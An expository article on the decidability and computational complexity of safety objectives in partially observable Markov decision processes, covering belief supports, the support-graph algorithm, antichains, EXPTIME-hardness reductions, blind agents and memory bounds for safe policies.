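# Decidability and complexity of safety objectives in partially observable Markov decision processes

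## The model, the safety objective and the two kinds of question

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that must choose actions whose outcomes are partly random, without seeing the full state of its surroundings. At each step the agent gets an observation, such as a sensor reading, but several states may produce the same observation. The textbook chapter *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012) lists uses of the model including robot navigation, medical treatment planning, spoken dialogue systems and the management of invasive species.

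Suppose some of the states are bad, such as those where a robot has fallen down the stairs or a patient has had a fatal dose. The agent is safe if it never enters a bad state, however long it runs. There is an algorithm that decides, for every POMDP, whether the agent can stay safe with probability one, though it is very slow in the worst case. Whether the agent can stay safe with a probability above 90% is undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers the question correctly for all POMDPs, even though this requirement is weaker. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) gives both results, and most of the theory is about the difference between them.

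The gap matters to anyone who wants a guarantee before deploying an agent. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts planners that sample possible futures with formal methods. The planners handle large problems and often find good behaviour, but they offer no proof of correctness in advance, so they are unsuitable where a mistake would have severe consequences. Formal methods provide that proof but generally don't scale to problems of realistic size. Better engineering can narrow the gap between the two approaches, but undecidability limits how far. The same limit applies to shields, which block a learning agent's unsafe actions, whenever the agent cannot see the whole state.

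### States, actions and observations

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that always knows the current state. It has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions and, for each state s and action a, a probability distribution over the next state. Write P(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a moves the process from s to s′. This probability does not depend on how the process reached s. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), which brought the subject from operations research into artificial intelligence, uses the example of a robot in an office building that sometimes stays where it is or goes too far when it tries to move. An MDP can model this because the robot is unsure what its action will do but always knows where it is.

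A corridor also sometimes looks like a corner to their robot, so the model needs a finite set Z of observations and a rule that connects states to observations. In Kaelbling and colleagues' rule, the agent receives observation z with probability O(s′, a, z) after action a has led to state s′. Chakraborty and colleagues use a simpler rule, in which each state has one fixed observation. The choice is a matter of convenience, because one can always include the observation in the state. For example, "in the corridor, and it looked like a corridor" and "in the corridor, and it looked like a corner" become two states, each with a fixed observation. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) note in *Revealing POMDPs* that one observation per state is enough for POMDPs in general.

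The agent knows the whole model, including every state, every probability, and either the starting state or the distribution it is drawn from. It lacks only the current state. So none of the difficulty described here comes from having to learn the model, and an agent that must also learn the probabilities faces an additional problem.

The agent must choose its actions using only its history, the sequence z₀ a₀ z₁ a₁ … zₜ of observations and actions so far. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history, with no limit on memory. A policy that used only the latest observation would do the same thing in every hallway that looks the same, which Kaelbling and colleagues call "hardly a promising approach". Policies may also choose actions at random, but this gains nothing for safety, so it is enough to consider deterministic ones. Once a policy is fixed, every event of interest,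 including "the process never enters a bad state", has a definite probability.

### Belief and belief support

Histories grow without end, and an agent needs some way to boil them down. The standard way is the belief, the probability distribution over states given the history. The agent does not have to recompute it from scratch at each step. If the current belief is b, the agent takes action a and then observes z, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

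b′(s′) = O(s′, a, z) · Σₛ P(s, a, s′) · b(s) / Pr(z | a, b)

The sum adds up, over all the states the process might have been in before, the probability that the action led to s′. It is multiplied by O(s′, a, z), the probability of observing z when action a leads to s′. If each state has one fixed observation, this factor is 1 or 0. The denominator is the overall probability of observing z, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

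Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four cells in a row. The third cell is a goal that the agent recognises, and the other three look alike. The agent can go east or west. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into a wall stays where it is. At the start the agent is equally likely to be in cell 1, 2 or 4. It goes east and does not see the goal. It is now in cell 1 only if it started in cell 1 or 2 and its move failed, which has probability ⅓ · 0.1 + ⅓ · 0.1, about 0.067. It is in cell 2 with probability ⅓ · 0.9 = 0.3, and in cell 4, against the wall, also with probability 0.3. These add up to 0.667, the probability of not seeing the goal, and dividing by this total gives beliefs of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 for cells 1, 2 and 4. If the agent goes east again and still does not see the goal, the beliefs become 0.100, 0.164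 and 0.736.

The belief is a sufficient statistic, so once it is known, the rest of the history gives no further information about the current state. One can therefore treat the POMDP as a fully observable MDP whose states are beliefs. However, there are infinitely many beliefs, since a probability can take any value between 0 and 1, and the usual algorithms for MDPs need a finite set of states.

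The belief support is the set of states to which the belief gives positive probability, the states the agent cannot yet rule out. After action a and observation z, the new support consists of the states that can produce z and that a can reach with positive probability from some state in the old support. Updating the support therefore requires no arithmetic. A POMDP with n states has finitely many supports, at most 2ⁿ − 1. In the row of four cells, the support was {1, 2, 4} both at the start and after two moves, although the probability of cell 4 had more than doubled.

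### Safety, reachability and absorbing bad states

A safety objective specifies a set of bad states, and an infinite run meets the objective if it never enters one of them. A reachability objective specifies a set of goal states, and a run meets the objective if it enters one of them at some time. A reach-avoid objective combines the two, requiring a run to reach a goal state without entering a bad state first.

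A run is safe exactly when it never reaches a bad state, so the highest probability of staying safe equals one minus the *lowest* probability of reaching a bad state. Most results on reachability concern the highest probability, where the agent is trying to reach the target states. These results do not directly carry over to an agent trying to avoid certain states, so much of the theory has to treat the two problems separately.

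We can assume that every bad state is absorbing, so that a process that enters it stays there whatever the agent does. This does not change the probability of staying safe under any policy, because a run that reaches a bad state has already failed and a run that stays safe never uses the altered transitions. With absorbing bad states, the process has failed exactly when its current state is bad, so the belief alone gives the probability that it has failed. The agent need not notice the failure. Chakraborty and colleagues give bad states their own observations, whereas the algorithms of Chatterjee and colleagues also cover bad states that produce the same observations as safe ones.

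### The tiger problem

The best-known small POMDP comes from the same 1998 paper by Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent stands before two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. Each arrangement initially has probability 0.5. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Listening does not move the tiger, and the agent hears it on the correct side with probability 0.85 and on the wrong side with probability 0.15. In the original, the agent receives 10 for opening the door without the tiger, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. After a door opens, the game restarts with the tiger placed at random. A safety objective requires removing this reset, so here the tiger's door leads to an absorbing bad state, the other door leads to an absorbing safe state, and the rewards are ignored.

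Suppose the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. The belief that it is on the left rises from 0.5 to 0.85. A second sound from the left brings it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), about 0.970, and a third to

0.85³ / (0.85³ + 0.15³) = 0.614 / 0.6175 ≈ 0.995.

A sound from the right cancels one from the left, so only the difference between the two counts matters. In the original game, the best policy over an unlimited run with discounted rewards is to keep listening until one side is ahead by two. If the reliability of listening drops from 0.85 to 0.65, the required lead rises to five.

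The belief support, meanwhile, is still {tiger left, tiger right} after three agreeing sounds. It would be the same after a thousand, because each sound has probability 0.15 of being wrong, so the tiger could still be on the right. The support would also be the same whether the agent heard correctly 51% or 99.9% of the time. Only perfect hearing would change it, since a single sound would then rule out one of the states.

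A support records which states are possible but not how likely each one is. This is enough information to decide whether a policy stays safe with probability 1. Fix a policy, and let p(s) be the probability that it stays safe if the process is in state s. From belief b, the probability of staying safe is the average Σₛ b(s) · p(s). No p(s) exceeds 1, so the average equals 1 only if p(s) = 1 for every state in the support. The average is then also 1 for any other belief that gives positive weight only to those states. If a policy is safe with probability 1 from one belief, it is therefore safe with probability 1 from every belief with the same support. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) states the same property for Büchi objectives, in which the agent must visit a goal infinitely often.

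This argument fails for probabilities below one. Many combinations of weights and state-by-state probabilities give an average of 0.9, and changing the weights can change the average.

### Probability one and probability above a threshold

In the safety version of the tiger problem, the agent can stay safe with probability one by listening forever and never opening a door. Allowing such useless policies is a known weakness of pure safety objectives, and reach-avoid objectives exist largely to exclude them. To make the safety question nontrivial, suppose the agent may listen three times and must then open a door.

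The qualitative question is whether some policy stays safe with probability one. Here no policy does, because after any three sounds the support contains both states, and each door is fatal in one of them. Qualitative analysis also covers a few related questions, such as whether some policy stays safe with positive probability.

The quantitative question concerns the safety value, which is the supremum over all policies of the probability of staying safe for ever, or the smallest number that no policy exceeds. In the three-sound game, the best policy is to avoid the side on which the agent heard the tiger more often. It succeeds when at least two of the three sounds were correct, which has probability 0.85³ + 3 · 0.85² · 0.15 = 0.93925. The threshold problem takes a POMDP and a number λ. In the strict form, some policy must stay safe with probability above λ; in the non-strict form, with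 probability at least λ. In this game, both answers are yes for λ = 0.9 and no for λ = 0.95. They differ only at λ = 0.93925, where the non-strict answer is yes and the strict answer is no. The distinction matters because an algorithm that can approximate a value as closely as one likes may still be unable to tell whether it equals λ.

Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, in *A Survey of Partial-Observation Stochastic Parity Games*, phrase the quantitative question as whether the value is at least λ. For the strict form, asking whether the value exceeds λ is the same as asking whether some policy does, since the value is a supremum over policies. For the non-strict form the two questions could differ, because the definition of the value does not guarantee that any policy attains it.

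An example from Chakraborty and colleagues, a robot moving in a grid, shows how a single policy gives a lower bound on the safety value. The robot sees only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it where it was. A simple policy goes right three times and then shuttles up and down between two recognisable cells. It gets the robot to the safe column if all three moves succeed, which has probability 0.9³ = 0.729. So the safety value is at least 0.729, and the answer to the strict threshold problem is *yes* for λ = 0.7. Showing that the answer is *no* for some higher λ is far harder, because the argument must cover every possible policy.

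Quantitative questions also depend more on the exact probabilities in the model than qualitative ones do. If the tiger-listener's hearing is made 99% reliable, its safety value rises from 0.939 to 0.9997, but the answer to the qualitative question is still no. *Average Case Analysis of the Classical Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) notes that for MDPs in general, small errors in the transition probabilities affect quantitative analysis but not qualitative analysis. The qualitative robustness covers only errors in the size of a positive probability. If the modeller wrote zero for something that can happen, the support is wrong and the guarantee no longer holds.

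### When the agent sees the state

If the agent observes the state, both questions are easy. For probability one, an algorithm starts with the set of all states that are not bad and removes any state in which every action has a positive probability of leaving the set. Removing a state may leave others without a good action, so the algorithm repeats this step until nothing changes. Each round removes at least one state, so there are at most as many rounds as states. From any remaining state, the agent always has an action that keeps it in the set.

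The quantitative question then reduces to a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. Let x(s) be the lowest probability of ever entering a bad state from s. Then x(s) = 1 for bad states and x(s) = 0 for the survivors of the first procedure. For every other state, the program requires x(s) ≤ Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) for each action a, and it makes the x(s) as large as these constraints allow. The safety value of s is 1 − x(s). Linear programs take polynomial time, and *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) states this result for both the highest and the lowest probability of reaching a set. The best policy needs no memory, only one fixed action per state. In *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995) gave an early algorithm for the related task of testing whether a specification holds with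 probability one whatever choices a scheduler makes. It runs in time quadratic in the size of the model.

With partial observation, the same linear program would need one unknown for each belief, and there are infinitely many beliefs. But the first procedure can be adapted by replacing states with supports, of which there are finitely many.

### Decidability and the complexity classes

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about infinitely many possible inputs, such as "Given a POMDP and a number λ, does some policy stay safe with probability above λ?" The problem is decidable if some algorithm halts on every input with the correct answer, and undecidable if no such algorithm exists, however much time and memory is allowed. The classic undecidable example is the halting problem, determining whether a given program ever stops. Undecidability is a property of the whole family of inputs,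 so particular inputs can still be easy, as the three-sound tiger problem was.

Semi-decidable problems lie between the two, since an algorithm confirms every yes-instance but may run forever on the others. The strict threshold problem for safety is semi-decidable. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if any policy beats the threshold, then so does some finite-state controller, a policy with finitely many memory states. An algorithm can therefore check all such controllers, smallest first, each in polynomial time. It will eventually find one that works if the answer is yes, but if the answer is no, it will search forever and the user will never learn whether to keep waiting.

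Decidable problems differ greatly in how much time and memory they take to solve. Complexity theorists classify them by how the worst-case time or memory grows with the input length n, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains. P contains the problems solvable in polynomial time, with a bound such as n² or n³, and researchers commonly treat these as the feasible problems. PSPACE contains those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, with no direct limit on time. EXPTIME (the encyclopedia writes EXP) contains those solvable in exponential time, with a bound such as 2ⁿ. Each class includes the one before it.

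A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, so that a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. It is complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. EXPTIME-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, because P is provably strictly smaller than EXPTIME. Researchers expect the same of PSPACE-complete problems, but the encyclopedia lists the separation of P from PSPACE as unproved.

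*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that, for agents that maximise reward, computing an optimal policy is P-complete when the agent observes the state, and PSPACE-complete when observation is partial and the number of steps is limited. The safety objective has no last step, and its probability-one question is EXPTIME-complete. The number of supports suggests why, since 30 states allow more than a billion of them. These are worst-case results, and an algorithm may run much faster on a model in which few supports ever occur. The threshold question is undecidable, so it belongs to none of these classes.

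## Deciding whether safety can be guaranteed with probability one

An algorithm can decide whether probability-one safety is achievable because the answer depends only on which events are possible. Any violation of safety happens after a finite number of steps. If a run of a policy enters a bad state at step k, the probability of those k steps is the probability of the starting state multiplied by the k transition probabilities along the way. Each of these factors is positive because the run is possible, so their product is also positive. However small that product is, it makes the policy's probability of staying safe less than one.

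A policy is safe with probability one (almost-sure safety) exactly when none of its possible runs ever enters a bad state (sure safety). The survey by Chatterjee and colleagues shows this with the argument that any violation happens after finitely many steps, and every finite sequence of steps that can occur has positive probability. The two properties differ for some other objectives. An agent that tosses a coin until it gets heads succeeds with probability one, but it never succeeds if every toss lands tails. That endless run can have probability zero because the failure doesn't happen at any particular step.

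If only the possible runs matter, we can replace chance with an opponent. In their 2009 paper, Chatterjee and colleagues treat a POMDP as a game in which the opponent picks the next state from all those that have positive probability. The agent can win this game with certainty exactly when it can stay safe with probability one in the POMDP. Many of the results below therefore come from the theory of games with imperfect information, in which one player sees only observations. Random choices do not help the agent. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007) show this in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* by taking any randomised policy that wins with certainty and fixing, for each history, one of the actions it might pick. Every run of the new policy is also a possible run of the old one, so none enters a bad state.

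### The algorithm

The algorithm applies the deletion procedure for fully observed processes to belief supports. First it builds a graph with a node for each support. Each action has one edge for each observation that may follow, and the edge leads to the updated support. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Delete every support that contains a bad state.
2. Delete every support in which each action has at least one edge to a deleted support.
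3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.

The supports that remain are the winning region.

The agent can stay safe from any remaining support. Each one has an action whose edges all lead to remaining supports, so the agent can play that action, update its support from the observation, and repeat. The true state is always in the support, and no remaining support contains a bad state. A policy can therefore choose its actions using only the current support.

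Conversely, every policy fails with positive probability from a deleted support. If the algorithm deleted the support in step 1, the process may already be in a bad state. If the algorithm deleted it in a later round, then whatever action the policy picks, some observation with positive probability leads to a support deleted earlier. Repeating this argument leads, with positive probability, to a support with a bad state after at most as many steps as there were rounds.

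Step 1 also covers bad states that the agent cannot distinguish from safe ones. If a support contains both kinds, the agent may have failed without noticing, so safety cannot have probability one.

In *Games with Imperfect Information*, Doyen and Raskin interpret the rounds as the number of steps for which the agent can guarantee safety. Let W₀ be the supports without a bad state, and let Wᵢ₊₁ be the supports in W₀ with an action whose edges all lead into Wᵢ. Then Wᵢ contains exactly those supports from which the agent can be certain of staying safe for the next i steps. The sets shrink until two in a row are equal, and they never change after that. So an agent that can guarantee safety for as many steps as there are supports can guarantee it forever.

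### An example in fog

Suppose a process has six states and two actions, a and b. States A1, A2 and D all produce the observation "fog", C produces "clear", and E produces "dim". X is bad and absorbing, and has its own observation.

- From A1, a leads to C and b leads to A2.
- From A2, a leads to X and b leads to C.
- From D, a leads to C and b leads to X.
- From C, a leads to A1 or A2 with probability ½ each, and b leads to E.
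- From E, either action leads to A2 or D with probability ½ each.

The six states have 63 non-empty subsets, but all states in a support share an observation, so only ten supports are possible: seven for fog and one each for C, E and X.

| Support | Action a leads to | Action b leads to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| {X} | {X} | {X} | deleted at the start |
| {A2, D} | {C} or {X} | {C} or {X} | deleted in round 1 |
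| {A1, A2, D} | {C} or {X} | {A2}, {C} or {X} | deleted in round 1 |
| {E} | {A2, D} | {A2, D} | deleted in round 2 |
| {A1} | {C} | {A2} | winning with a or b |
| {A2} | {X} | {C} | winning with b |
| {D} | {C} | {X} | winning with a |
| {A1, A2} | {C} or {X} | {A2} or {C} | winning with b |
| {A1, D} | {C} | {A2} or {X} | winning with a |
| {C} | {A1, A2} | {E} | winning with a |

{A2} and {D} are both winning, but their union {A2, D} is not. Only b is safe in A2 and only a is safe in D, so the agent has no safe action when it cannot tell the two states apart. The algorithm therefore deletes {A2, D} in round 1. Both actions in E lead to {A2, D}, so the algorithm deletes {E} in round 2. In round 3, b in C leads to a deleted support, but a still leads to {A1, A2}, so {C} survives and the algorithm stops. To stay safe forever from C, the agent can play a, then play b until it observes that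 it is back in C. It then repeats the same steps.

The safety value from E is ½. The agent arrives in A2 or D with equal probability, and whichever action it picks leads to an unsafe state from one of them. If it avoids the unsafe state, it reaches C and can stay safe from then on.

The example also shows what goes wrong when the procedure runs on states instead of supports. Starting from E, an agent that saw the state could stay safe with certainty, so the state-based procedure would delete only X and allow b in C. A safety filter built this way would let the agent reach a situation where it has to guess.

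### Exponential time, and how antichains save work

If the POMDP has n states, the graph has at most 2ⁿ − 1 supports, each with at most one outgoing edge for every pair of action and observation. The algorithm looks at each edge only once. When it deletes a support, it follows the incoming edges backwards and crosses out the actions they belong to. When it crosses out the last action of a support, it deletes that support too. The running time is therefore roughly proportional to the size of the graph, which is at most exponential in the size of the POMDP, so the problem is in EXPTIME.

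The graph's size depends heavily on what the agent can observe. Thirty states allow more than a billion supports only if they all produce the same observation. If they are split into ten groups of three, each with its own observation, there are 70 possible supports, seven for each group.

If an agent can stay safe from a support s, the same policy also keeps it safe from any smaller support contained in s. The algorithm can therefore avoid listing all the supports and store only the maximal winning ones, since every other winning support is a subset of one of these. The maximal winning supports form an antichain, meaning that none of them contains another.

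In the fog example, the algorithm starts with the antichain {A1, A2, D}, {C}, {E}. In fog, action a is safe if A2 is not in the support, and b is safe if D is not in it. So the first round replaces {A1, A2, D} with {A1, D} and {A1, A2}. The next round removes {E}, because {A2, D} is not a subset of either new set. The result is {A1, A2}, {A1, D}, {C}, which represent all six winning supports.

Chatterjee and colleagues showed in 2007 that the whole computation can run on antichains, without building the support graph. They extended an earlier method for safety to a much wider class of objectives. For safety, the final antichain also gives a policy directly, as Doyen and Raskin explain. Each set in the antichain comes with an action for which every possible successor support lies inside some set in the antichain. The policy remembers a set that contains the current support and plays that set's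 action. In the fog example, the policy uses three memory states, one for each set.

Antichains do not remove the exponential worst case. An antichain can be exponentially large. For example, thirty states with the same observation allow one with 155,117,520 sets. Even when the antichain is small, a single round can be slow. An action is safe only if, for every observation that might follow, the next support fits inside some stored set. To find the largest supports with this property, the algorithm has to combine the choices of stored set for the different observations, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of observations.

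Doyen and Raskin show that antichains cannot be combined in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof shows that a fast method would solve the independent-set problem, which is NP-complete and asks for a large group of points in a network with no two of them linked. For each link, take the two sets that each leave out one of its ends. A group avoids containing both ends exactly when it fits inside at least one of these sets. Combining the pairs for all the links therefore yields exactly the maximal independent sets. The case for antichains is thus empirical, since the number of stored sets often stays small in practice.

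### Why no fast algorithm exists

Any algorithm for this problem takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof uses alternating Turing machines. An ordinary Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a control state and a head that moves along a tape, reading and rewriting one cell at a time. An alternating machine can have several possible moves at a step. At "or" steps, a player who wants the machine to accept chooses the move, and at "and" steps, an opponent chooses it. The machine accepts its input if the first player can force it into an accepting state. The problems that such machines can solve with a polynomial amount of tape are exactly the problems in EXPTIME. *Parity Games, Imperfect Information and Structural Complexity* (2017) also starts from this result.

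A hardness proof must therefore turn any such machine and its input into a POMDP of polynomial size in which the agent can stay safe with probability one exactly when the machine accepts. The agent chooses the machine's move at "or" steps, and the process chooses it at random at "and" steps. The POMDP cannot have a separate state for each possible content of the tape, because there are too many. For example, a hundred cells with three possible symbols each have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible contents.

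The reduction that Chatterjee and colleagues spelled out in 2007 avoids this by making the agent keep track of the tape. The agent sees the control state, the head position and every move, so it can work out from its history what each cell should contain. Whenever the machine reads a symbol, the agent must declare the one under the head. The POMDP's state records only one cell, which the process picks at random at the start. The hidden part of the state stores this cell's number and current symbol. If the head is on that cell and the agent declares the wrong symbol, the process moves to a bad state.

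The agent does not know which cell the process is tracking, and as long as it declares the right symbols, its observations do not depend on the choice of cell. On a tape of 100 cells, its first false claim therefore concerns the tracked cell with probability 1/100. A 1% chance of exposure may be acceptable if the agent only has to be safe with probability 0.9, but it rules out every dishonest policy if the requirement is probability one, so the agent must then simulate the machine faithfully. The construction needs relatively few states. With ten control states and 100 cells, there are 10 × 100 × 100 × 3 = 300,000 combinations of control state, head position, tracked cell and symbol. The POMDP also has to record the latest move, which multiplies this by a modest factor.

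This version of the reduction is for reachability, where the agent must bring the machine to an accepting state. Safety needs one more step, because a machine may run forever without accepting or rejecting, and the agent would be safe in such a run. For closely related questions, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009) prevent endless runs by adding a clock. A machine with polynomial tape has at most exponentially many configurations, so if the first player can force acceptance, it can do so within some exponential number of steps. The modified machine counts its steps on the tape and rejects when it reaches that number. The counter needs only polynomially many binary digits, so it fits on the tape.

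Rejection leads to a bad state and acceptance to an absorbing safe one. If the machine accepts, an honest agent that plays the winning choices reaches acceptance in every run. If the machine does not accept, every honest policy has some series of "and" choices that ends in rejection. The process picks each available move with positive probability, so it makes this series of choices with positive probability. The agent can therefore be safe with probability one exactly when the machine accepts. Together with the support algorithm, this reduction shows that the problem is EXPTIME-complete.

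Reif dealt with reachability games in 1984, but a matching lower bound for safety was missing until *On the Power of Imperfect Information* (Berwanger and Doyen, 2008) supplied one. The paper translates parity games with imperfect information, which were already known to be EXPTIME-complete, into safety games of polynomial size. In a parity game, every position has a number, and the player wins if the smallest number that comes up infinitely often is even. If the player can win such a game with n positions, it can win so that no odd number comes up more than 2ⁿ times without a smaller number in between. One counter for each odd number can therefore replace the parity condition, provided that no counter ever overflows. The opponent secretly picks which counter to enforce, so the player has to keep all of them from overflowing.

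Restricting the shape of the model does not necessarily make the problem easier either. *Parity Games, Imperfect Information and Structural Complexity* proves that reachability games with imperfect information remain EXPTIME-hard on graphs with entanglement at most 2 and directed pathwidth at most 3. Both quantities measure how complicated a graph's cycles are, and these bounds are very low. In the proof, the player writes out the whole tape at each step, and the opponent may once secretly memorise three neighbouring symbols and compare them with the next version of the tape. This secret memory serves the same purpose as the hidden cell.

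### Agents that see nothing

In a blind POMDP, every state gives the same observation, so a policy is a fixed sequence of actions, and each action from a support leads to exactly one next support. The agent can stay safe with probability one exactly when the support graph has an infinite path from the initial support that visits only supports without a bad state. Since there are finitely many supports, such a path must eventually revisit a support, and the agent can then repeat that cycle forever.

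Suppose that the agent in the fog example cannot tell fog from clear weather and starts in C. Action b leads to {E} and then to {A2, D}, where each action is fatal in one of the two states. Action a leads to {A1, A2}, where a can lead to X and b leads to {A2, C}, because the agent may or may not be out of the fog. In {A2, C}, a can again lead to X, and b leads to {C, E}. From {C, E}, a leads to {A1, A2, D} and b leads to {A2, D, E}, and in both supports each action can lead to X. So a blind agent can be certain of surviving four steps but not five. To stay safe forever, an agent needs to observe only whether the fog has cleared.

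An algorithm can look for an endless path without storing the graph. It guesses one action after another and remembers only the current support, which takes n bits, and the number of steps so far. If it gets through 2ⁿ steps without meeting a bad state, it must have visited some support twice, so a safe cycle exists. Nondeterministic polynomial space equals PSPACE, so the blind case is in PSPACE. In the general case, the agent needs a safe action after every observation that may come. An alternating machine can check all these branches in polynomial space, and alternating polynomial space equals EXPTIME, so the general case is in EXPTIME.

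Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan prove in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of Randomization in Finite State Monitors* that the blind problem is also PSPACE-hard. They study monitors, which are automata that read an infinite stream of events, change state partly at random, and raise an alarm by entering a state they never leave. If we treat the events as actions and the alarm state as the bad state, some stream avoids the alarm with probability one exactly when a blind agent can stay safe with probability one.

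Their proof also hides a tape cell in the monitor's state. The machine is deterministic with polynomial tape, and the stream has to list its computation step by step, giving the head position, the control state and the symbol under the head. The monitor sometimes switches at random from its hidden cell to the cell under the head, so any false step raises the alarm with positive probability. After an accepting computation, the monitor restarts. If the machine accepts its input, the stream that repeats the correct computation forever passes with probability one. If the machine rejects, every stream contains infinitely many errors and raises the alarm with probability one. The safety value of these monitors is therefore either 1 or 0, and deciding which is already PSPACE-hard.

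The survey by Chatterjee and colleagues takes the lower bound from a different problem, whether a nondeterministic automaton accepts every word. Chadha and colleagues looked for an easy reduction from this problem to their own and did not find one. One obstacle is that a safety objective does not require the agent to finish. The natural idea is to have the agent spell out a word that the automaton might reject, announce that the word is complete, and fail if the automaton can accept it, but the agent can stay safe by spelling forever. The reduction therefore needs something that forces the agent to finish, as the clock does in the reduction above.

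### How much memory a safe policy needs

Tracking the current support is always enough, so a policy needs at most 2ⁿ − 1 memory states. Chatterjee and colleagues show in the 2009 paper that some POMDPs require a number of memory states exponential in n, even for randomized policies. Berwanger and Doyen had already proved an exponential lower bound for deterministic policies in safety games, using loops of prime length as counters.

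The POMDP in the 2009 paper has a start state that the agent can recognise, a bad state and several loops. The loops have prime lengths (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), and the agent cannot tell any of the states in them apart. There is one numbered action for each loop and an extra action, #. From the start state, any numbered action takes the process to the first state of a random loop. Inside a loop, a numbered action moves the process to the next state with probability ½ and back to the start state otherwise, and the last state is followed by the first. The exception is that action i leads to the bad state from the last state of loop i. Action # leads back to the start state from the last state of any loop, and to the bad state from everywhere else.

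The four loops with 2, 3, 5 and 7 states have 17 states in total. The agent does not know which loop it is in, but it can count the steps since it last saw the start state. After j steps, the process is in the last state of its loop exactly when the loop's length divides j. The agent can play action 1 when j is odd, and action 2 when j is even but not divisible by 3. When j = 6, actions 1 and 2 are both unsafe, but action 3 is safe. When j = 30, only action 4 is safe. When j = 210, every numbered action is fatal in one of the loops, so the agent has to play #, which is safe in all of them. At every smaller count, # is fatal in at least one loop.

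The agent therefore has to distinguish 210 counts. While the observations stay the same, a deterministic controller with fewer than 210 memory states must be in the same memory state at count 210 as at some earlier count, so it plays the same action both times. The action # is unsafe at the earlier count and a numbered action is unsafe at 210, so the controller fails with positive probability between two visits to the start state. Because it returns to the start repeatedly, it eventually fails with probability one. Chatterjee and colleagues prove the same for randomised controllers. So a controller with too little memory stays safe forever with probability 0, although one with enough memory can do so with probability 1.

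A controller that counts only up to 30 before starting over, and plays action 4 at every multiple of 30, first fails at count 210. Each time the process leaves the start state, it reaches that count with probability 2⁻²⁰⁹, about 10⁻⁶³. So 30 memory states are enough for any period that could matter in practice, and 210 are needed only to guarantee safety with probability one over an infinite run.

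The memory needed grows much faster than the model, since the sum of the first n primes grows only a little faster than n², whereas their product is larger than 2ⁿ. The loops for the first ten primes have 129 states in all, and a safe policy for them needs 6,469,693,230 memory states, which can be encoded in 33 bits. In general, an agent can record its support with one bit per state of the model. Exponential time goes into working out beforehand which actions keep the support inside the winning region, and storing the answer takes exponential space unless a simple rule describes it, as one does for the primes.

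## Positive probability, near-certainty and objectives with a goal

The support algorithm decides whether an agent can stay safe with probability one. Other questions are whether the agent can stay safe with positive probability, whether it can stay safe with probability arbitrarily close to one, and whether it can reach a goal with probability one. These questions need different methods, and some are undecidable.

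### Any chance of staying safe

Positive safety is the problem of deciding whether some policy has a probability above zero of staying safe forever. In their 2009 paper, Chatterjee and colleagues use a hidden chain with four states and a single action to show that assigning each edge of the support graph a fixed positive probability and solving the result as a fully observed process can give wrong answers.

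From state 0, the process moves to state 1 or state 2 with probability ½ each. State 2 is absorbing. From state 1, the process stays put with probability ½ and otherwise moves to state 3, which is bad and absorbing. States 0, 1 and 2 produce the same observation, and state 3 has its own. The agent has no choices to make. From state 1, the process eventually reaches state 3 with probability 1, so the safety value is ½, the probability that the first move leads to state 2.

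In the support graph, {0} leads to {1, 2}, and {1, 2} leads either back to itself or to {3}. If the edge to {3} has a fixed positive probability, a process that keeps returning to {1, 2} will take it sooner or later. The support graph therefore implies that the run fails with probability one. In the real process, the probability of that edge shrinks at every step. After the first move, the belief in state 1 is ½, so the chance of falling next is ¼. Each step without a fall is evidence for state 2, and the belief in state 1 drops to ⅓, then ⅕, then 1/9. The probability of surviving every step is

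¾ · ⅚ · 9/10 · 17/18 · … = ½,

whereas a constant risk of ¼ would bring it down to zero. The support {1, 2} is the same at every step, so it cannot represent the growing evidence.

Chatterjee and colleagues fix the method by going back from supports to single states. Positive safety holds exactly when the process can get from the start to some state s along a path of safe states, and an agent that knew it was in s could stay safe with probability one. In the hidden chain, s is state 2.

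If such a state s exists, the agent can play the actions along the path and then act as if it were in s. This assumption is correct with positive probability, though the agent may never find out whether it is.

Now suppose there is no such state. Then for every safe state, the support containing only that state lies outside the winning region. Let η be the smallest positive transition probability and N the number of supports. After any history, every policy fails within the next N steps with probability at least η^N. The probability of surviving k blocks of N steps is therefore at most (1 − η^N)^k, which tends to zero as k grows.

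So an algorithm can compute the winning region, find which single states it contains, and search the ordinary graph of states for a path to one of them. This takes exponential time, nearly all of it for the winning region. The argument also bounds the safety value. A shortest path in a model with n states has at most n − 1 steps, so from a known starting state the value is either 0 or at least η^(n−1). For example, with ten states and no positive probability below 0.1, a nonzero value is at least one in a billion.

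Chatterjee and colleagues prove that positive safety is also EXPTIME-hard by changing one detail of the reduction from alternating machines. When the simulated machine accepts, the process returns to the start instead of stopping. If the machine accepts its input, an agent can stay safe with probability one by repeating the simulation faithfully forever. If it does not, every repetition has at least some fixed positive probability of failure, so the agent eventually fails with probability one. The safety value of these POMDPs is therefore either 1 or 0, and deciding which takes exponential time in the worst case.

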